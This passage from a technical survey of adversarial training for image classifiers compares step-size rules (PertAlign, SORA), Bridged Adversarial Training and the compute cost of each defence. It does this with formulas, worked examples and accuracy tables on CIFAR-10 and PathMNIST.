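where η is the random start and δ is the training step. FGSM training already computes the first gradient to build the attack. The second comes from the backward pass that updates the weights, extended by one layer to reach the pixels, so PertAlign is almost free.

In one FGSM run, PertAlign started to fall around batch 3,775, and accuracies against FGSM and PGD visibly separated around batch 3,825. GradAlign's cosine fell at about the same time as PertAlign, but computing it requires an additional gradient. For small steps, 1 − PertAlign depends only on the part of Hδ that is perpendicular to the gradient. PertAlign therefore does not detect curvature that changes only the gradient's length, and neither does GradAlign's cosine.

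SORA's rule for the step size uses a related quantity that does respond to curvature along the path. Let g be the gradient at the random start, g′ the gradient at the training input and p the sign of g. The ratio

v = p·g′ / ‖g‖₁

compares the slope in the FGSM direction at the two points. A quadratic loss has a slope that changes at a constant rate, so after a step of size α its peak lies at

α* = α / (1 − v)

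For example, if a step of 8/255 halves the slope, the predicted peak is at 16/255. If the slope has not fallen, the quadratic has no peak ahead, so SORA uses its maximum step, which is twice the budget.

In training, SORA replaces α in the numerator with the constant 0.02 (about 5/255). It averages v over recent batches and applies the resulting α* to the next batch. It draws the step for each pixel value at random between 0 and α*, so the average step equals the budget when α* is at its maximum.

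The constant numerator matters more than it appears from the derivation. In the earlier profile, with a margin of 3 − 20t + 25t², the classifier is wrong between 1.6/255 and 4.8/255 and correct again by 8/255. The loss is almost flat at 8/255, so v is close to zero and the quadratic formula places the peak at 7.9/255, where the classifier is correct. With the constant numerator, α* is about 5/255, and random sampling brings the average step to 2.5/255, which is within the range where the classifier fails.

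SORA takes the maximum step when the profile is S-shaped. While the training input is on the steep part, the slope there exceeds the initial slope and v is above 1. At the end of the symmetric sigmoid, the two slopes are equal and v is 1. The maximum step is sensible in both cases because the loss is highest at the far end of the path.

Teymourian and colleagues compared training methods on an 18-layer residual network, keeping each method's settings fixed across datasets:

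| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | PathMNIST, clean | PathMNIST, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 79.05% | 43.95% | 74.86% | 1.90% |
| ELLE | 83.74% | 40.63% | 79.80% | 34.60% |
| SORA | 79.90% | 43.83% | 84.88% | 35.54% |
| Two-step PGD | 83.78% | 42.30% | 83.49% | 40.84% |
| Ten-step PGD | 79.37% | 46.15% | 77.62% | 50.70% |

On CIFAR-10, SORA used its maximum step for nearly the whole run, so the adaptive rule had almost no effect and the result matched N-FGSM's. On PathMNIST, the step kept changing, and removing the adaptive rule reduced accuracy against ten-step PGD from 45.56% to 17.23%. Removing only the random sampling left it at 45.35%.

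SORA's large advantage over N-FGSM on PathMNIST is partly due to tuning, because Teymourian and colleagues chose SORA's constant and averaging rate on that dataset. Raising the constant from 0.02 to 0.05 cut SORA's accuracy against PGD to 19.90%. Halving N-FGSM's step raised its accuracy to 37.08% on PathMNIST but lowered it from 48.73% to 39.84% on CIFAR-10. SORA's default settings do transfer better across these two datasets, but on Tiny ImageNet with a wide residual network, SORA scored 14.31% under AutoAttack and N-FGSM scored 16.58%.

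### Bridged Adversarial Training

Instead of predicting the loss further along the path, a defence can evaluate the network there. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Bridged Adversarial Training*, modify TRADES, which trains on the clean loss plus a penalty on the difference between the clean and adversarial outputs:

ℓ(x) + β·KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + δ) )

Here p is the vector of class probabilities, β is a fixed weight and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another.

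Kim and colleagues argue that the two terms conflict. The clean loss pushes the correct class's probability up at x, while the KL penalty pulls it down towards its value at x + δ. The pull on each class is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio between its two probabilities, so it grows with the damage that the attack does. In a TRADES run, the gradients of the two terms had opposite effects on the clean margin from the third epoch to the fortieth. (Margin here means the correct class's probability minus the next highest.)

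Their remedy divides the path into m segments and penalises the change over each one:

ℓ(x) + β·Σ KL( p(x + (k/m)·δ) ‖ p(x + ((k+1)/m)·δ) ), for k from 0 to m − 1

The default is m = 2, which adds only the midpoint. The attack itself is ordinary PGD on the cross-entropy loss.

A two-class example shows which curves this objective favours. Suppose the correct class's probability is 0.9 at the clean input and 0.1 at the adversarial input:

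| Probability at the midpoint | TRADES penalty | Bridged penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.76 | 0.88 |
| 0.89 | 1.76 | 1.71 |

The bridged penalty is half as large as the TRADES penalty when the probability falls evenly along the path, and almost the same when nearly all of the fall comes in the second half. It therefore penalises gradual changes less than abrupt ones. It can also detect a peak in the loss between the endpoints. If the probability is 0.9 at both ends and 0.1 at the midpoint, the TRADES penalty is zero and the bridged penalty is 3.52. With m = 2, however, it misses a peak that lies entirely between the clean input and the midpoint.

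The paper also proves that a version of this objective bounds the error under attack when there are two classes. The intuition is that if the classifier predicts different classes at the two ends of the path, its prediction must change within at least one segment, and the penalty for that segment is large.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with a wide residual network, ten PGD steps and β = 5. During the first 40 epochs, its weight updates increased the clean margin more than TRADES updates did. The researchers report better and more stable robustness, especially at large budgets. On MNIST, ordinary adversarial training failed to reach adequate accuracy above ε = 0.35, and TRADES kept high clean accuracy but little robustness at ε = 0.4 and above. The argument for bridging concerns this conflict during training and does not depend on the loss being S-shaped.

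### What an extra pass buys

The table counts passes through the network for each batch, including those for the weight update. The counts for SOAR come from Ma and colleagues, and those for SORA and PGD come from Teymourian and colleagues. The CURE and bridged counts come from applying the same counting method to their algorithms.

| Training | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 1 |
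| FGSM, N-FGSM or SORA | 2 | 2 |
| CURE | 2 | 3 |
| Two-step PGD | 3 | 3 |
| SOAR | 3 | 4 |
| Ten-step PGD | 11 | 11 |
| Bridged, ten-step PGD, one midpoint | 13 | 11 |

These pass counts understate the compute that curvature penalties need. CURE and SOAR, like GradAlign, use double backpropagation, so their final backward pass takes more compute. On a wide residual network, an epoch took 26.5 minutes with SOAR and 19 minutes with ten-step PGD training, although SOAR needs about a third as many passes. The bridged method's last backward pass is also larger than a normal one because it covers three versions of each image.

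Sampling the loss at more points on the path takes only forward passes. In the sigmoid example, forward passes at t = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 would give losses of 0.15, 1.00 and 1.85, enough to show both the steep climb and the start of the plateau. A single measurement of curvature at the clean input cannot show both. The extra points are less useful for finding a better direction, because that requires another gradient.

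For training, a second gradient step seems to be a better use of the same computation than a second-order expansion. On CIFAR-10, two-step PGD needed one fewer backward pass than SOAR and reached 42.30% accuracy under AutoAttack, while SOAR could not have exceeded 18.25%. The networks differed, so the size of that gap is uncertain. Two-step PGD and SORA were compared on the same network. On PathMNIST, two-step PGD needed one more forward and one more backward pass than SORA, and reached 40.84% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 35.54% for SORA.
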